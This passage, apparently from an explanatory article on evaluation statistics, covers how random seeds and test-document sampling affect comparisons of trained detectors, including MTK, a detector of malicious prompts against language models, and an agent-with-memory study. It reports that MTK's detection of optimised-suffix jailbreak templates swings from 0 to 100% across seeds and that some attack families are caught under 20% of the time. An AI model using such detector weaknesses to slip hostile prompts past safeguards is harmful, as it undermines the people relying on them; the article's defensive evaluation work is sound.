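0.0032/S + 0.0184/(S × M) + 0.1313/(S × M) + 0.0911/M.

The last term applies only to claims about new maps, and it doesn't contain S. The formula gives these margins of error at the 95% level, in percentage points:

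| Seeds | Maps | Margin for the same maps | Margin for new maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64 | ±2.7 | ±7.9 |
| 300 | 64 | ±0.8 | ±7.4 |
| 30 | 640 | ±2.1 | ±3.1 |

Using ten times as many maps would cut the margin of error for a claim about new maps by more than half, while the same increase in seeds would hardly reduce it. Comparing the two agents on the same maps cancels only part of the map effect. Reveron-Fonseca calculates that a margin of ±5 points for the difference between the agents takes 21 seeds on the same maps and 178 for new ones.

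The study also shows that reducing each run to a yes or no loses information. Under one rule, an agent had "acquired" the task if its success rate passed a set level twice in a row. Replaying the same 30 agents with memory changed this result for 8 of them. An evaluator would need 93 paired seeds to detect a 10-point difference in the share of agents that acquire the task, but only 11 to detect a 10-point difference in the success rate itself. Recording only whether a detector's TPR passed 90% on each seed could lose information in the same way.

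The sizes of the four parts are specific to this task and these small networks. A detector that always gives the same score to the same document has no variation from replays, and clean documents may differ from one another more or less than the maps do. An evaluator can estimate the parts for another detector by running a short pilot and recording every score for every seed and document.

### Choosing a seed after seeing the results

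Publishing only the best seed's result makes a method look better than it is. In the five-seed example, A's best AUROC is 0.94, but its average is 0.906. If the evaluator compared 0.94 with B's average of 0.886, the gap would grow from 0.020 to 0.054. When results are normally distributed, the best of five seeds is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 is 2.25 above it.

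MTK's released code sets a different seed for each language model: 27 for Llama-2, 143 for Llama-3, 47 for Mistral and 56 for Vicuna. Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the evaluation with every seed from 0 to 49, plus the released seed where it was outside that range. By average AUROC, the released seed ranked second for Llama-2 and first for the other three models.

They do not infer why these seeds were selected, and the rankings alone can't show the reason. Whatever it was, a reader who treats a released seed's result as typical will expect too much from a new run.

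Average AUROC changed relatively little across the seeds, but detection of individual attack families could change completely, so a result from one seed can be misleading. On Mistral, at a 5% false-alarm limit, MTK with the released seed caught every prompt from SAA, the family of templates with an optimised suffix. Across the 50 seeds, its TPR on SAA ranged from 0 to 100%, with a median of 30.3%.

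Because MTK's seed changes three things at once, Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the experiment, redrawing only the reference prompts and keeping the test prompts and the isolation forest fixed. The TPR still ranged from 0 to 100%, so the choice of reference prompts alone can cause the change. They don't claim that it is always the main cause, because the variation between sets of reference prompts was not consistently larger than the uncertainty from sampling the test prompts.

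On Llama-2 they found one way a lucky draw can help. The collection that supplies most of MTK's malicious reference prompts contains three texts with formatting errors, which are often close to SAA prompts in MTK's comparisons. The AUROC on SAA tended to be higher when a draw included more of these texts, with a rank correlation of 0.83 over 50 draws. The reference set for the released seed contained all three, and replacing them with ordinary malicious prompts lowered the AUROC on SAA.

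In every run, regardless of the seed, MTK caught less than 20% of the prompts in at least one family of 50 or more.

A developer can train a detector with 50 seeds, choose the best one on validation documents and deploy that detector, as long as the published result comes from document that played no part in the choice. But if the seed also determines the test prompts, a high result may only mean that the prompts were easy, and users won't get that advantage.

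### A design for comparing two methods

The first decision is which claim the experiment should support, because the claim determines the unit of analysis:

| Claim | Unit | What has to vary |
|---|---|---|
| This trained detector beats that one on documents of this kind | document, or target question if the poisoned documents come in groups | the test documents |
| This method beats that one on these test documents | seed | everything random in training and calibration |
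| This method beats that one on documents of this kind | both seed and document | both |

Testing the first claim doesn't require repeated training. Bouthillier and colleagues point out that for a model trained by someone else, such as one bought as an online service, the test data is the only remaining source of variation. If the detector's answers to the same query vary, the evaluator can also repeat each query to measure that variation.

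For claims about methods, the following procedure avoids the mistakes described above:

1. **Fix the seeds before the first run.** Reveron-Fonseca wrote a plan with a rule for generating the seeds and recorded a digital fingerprint of it, so that any later change would be visible. In the study's second part, the seeds used for tuning played no role in the final comparison.

2. **Use enough seeds.** Six is the minimum for a two-sided sign-flip test at the 0.05 level, and a smaller true difference needs more. A pilot can estimate the number, but only roughly. By the usual approximation, the differences in the five-seed example suggest that four seeds would give 80% power to detect a gap of 0.01. But five differences measure their own variance so imprecisely that the true requirement could be 33.

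3. **Vary as much as possible between seeds and as little as possible within a pair.** Each seed should bring new initial weights, reference examples and calibration documents, and both methods should receive the same ones wherever they can. Separate seeds for the separate random choices make it possible to find out later which of them mattered.

4. **Don't treat reshuffled data as new data.** If every seed divides the same collection into training and test sets again, the results share documents. A paired t-test over the seeds then has the same fault as one over cross-validation folds, and adding seeds makes the fault worse. Keeping one test set fixed avoids this, but limits the seed-based test to claims about that set.

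5. **Report every run.** The report should list both results for each seed, including failed runs and the reason for any repetition. Reveron-Fonseca had to stop two runs, repeated both with the same seeds and kept the partial output. A file with every score for every seed and document would let readers calculate the uncertainty from both sources.

6. **Record the hardware and software.** The same seed may not reproduce a result elsewhere. Bouthillier and colleagues got different results from different graphics processors and from different versions of their software, and on one of their five tasks the results varied even with every seed fixed.

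7. **State in advance how large a difference would matter.** Reveron-Fonseca predicted that the agent with memory would beat a memory-free agent of the same size by at least 15 points, even if the memory-free agent could see how much time had passed. On 64 new maps, which the study opened only once, the gap over 20 seeds was 3.3 points, with an adjusted p-value of 0.041. The study reports the prediction as not supported, although the difference was statistically significant.
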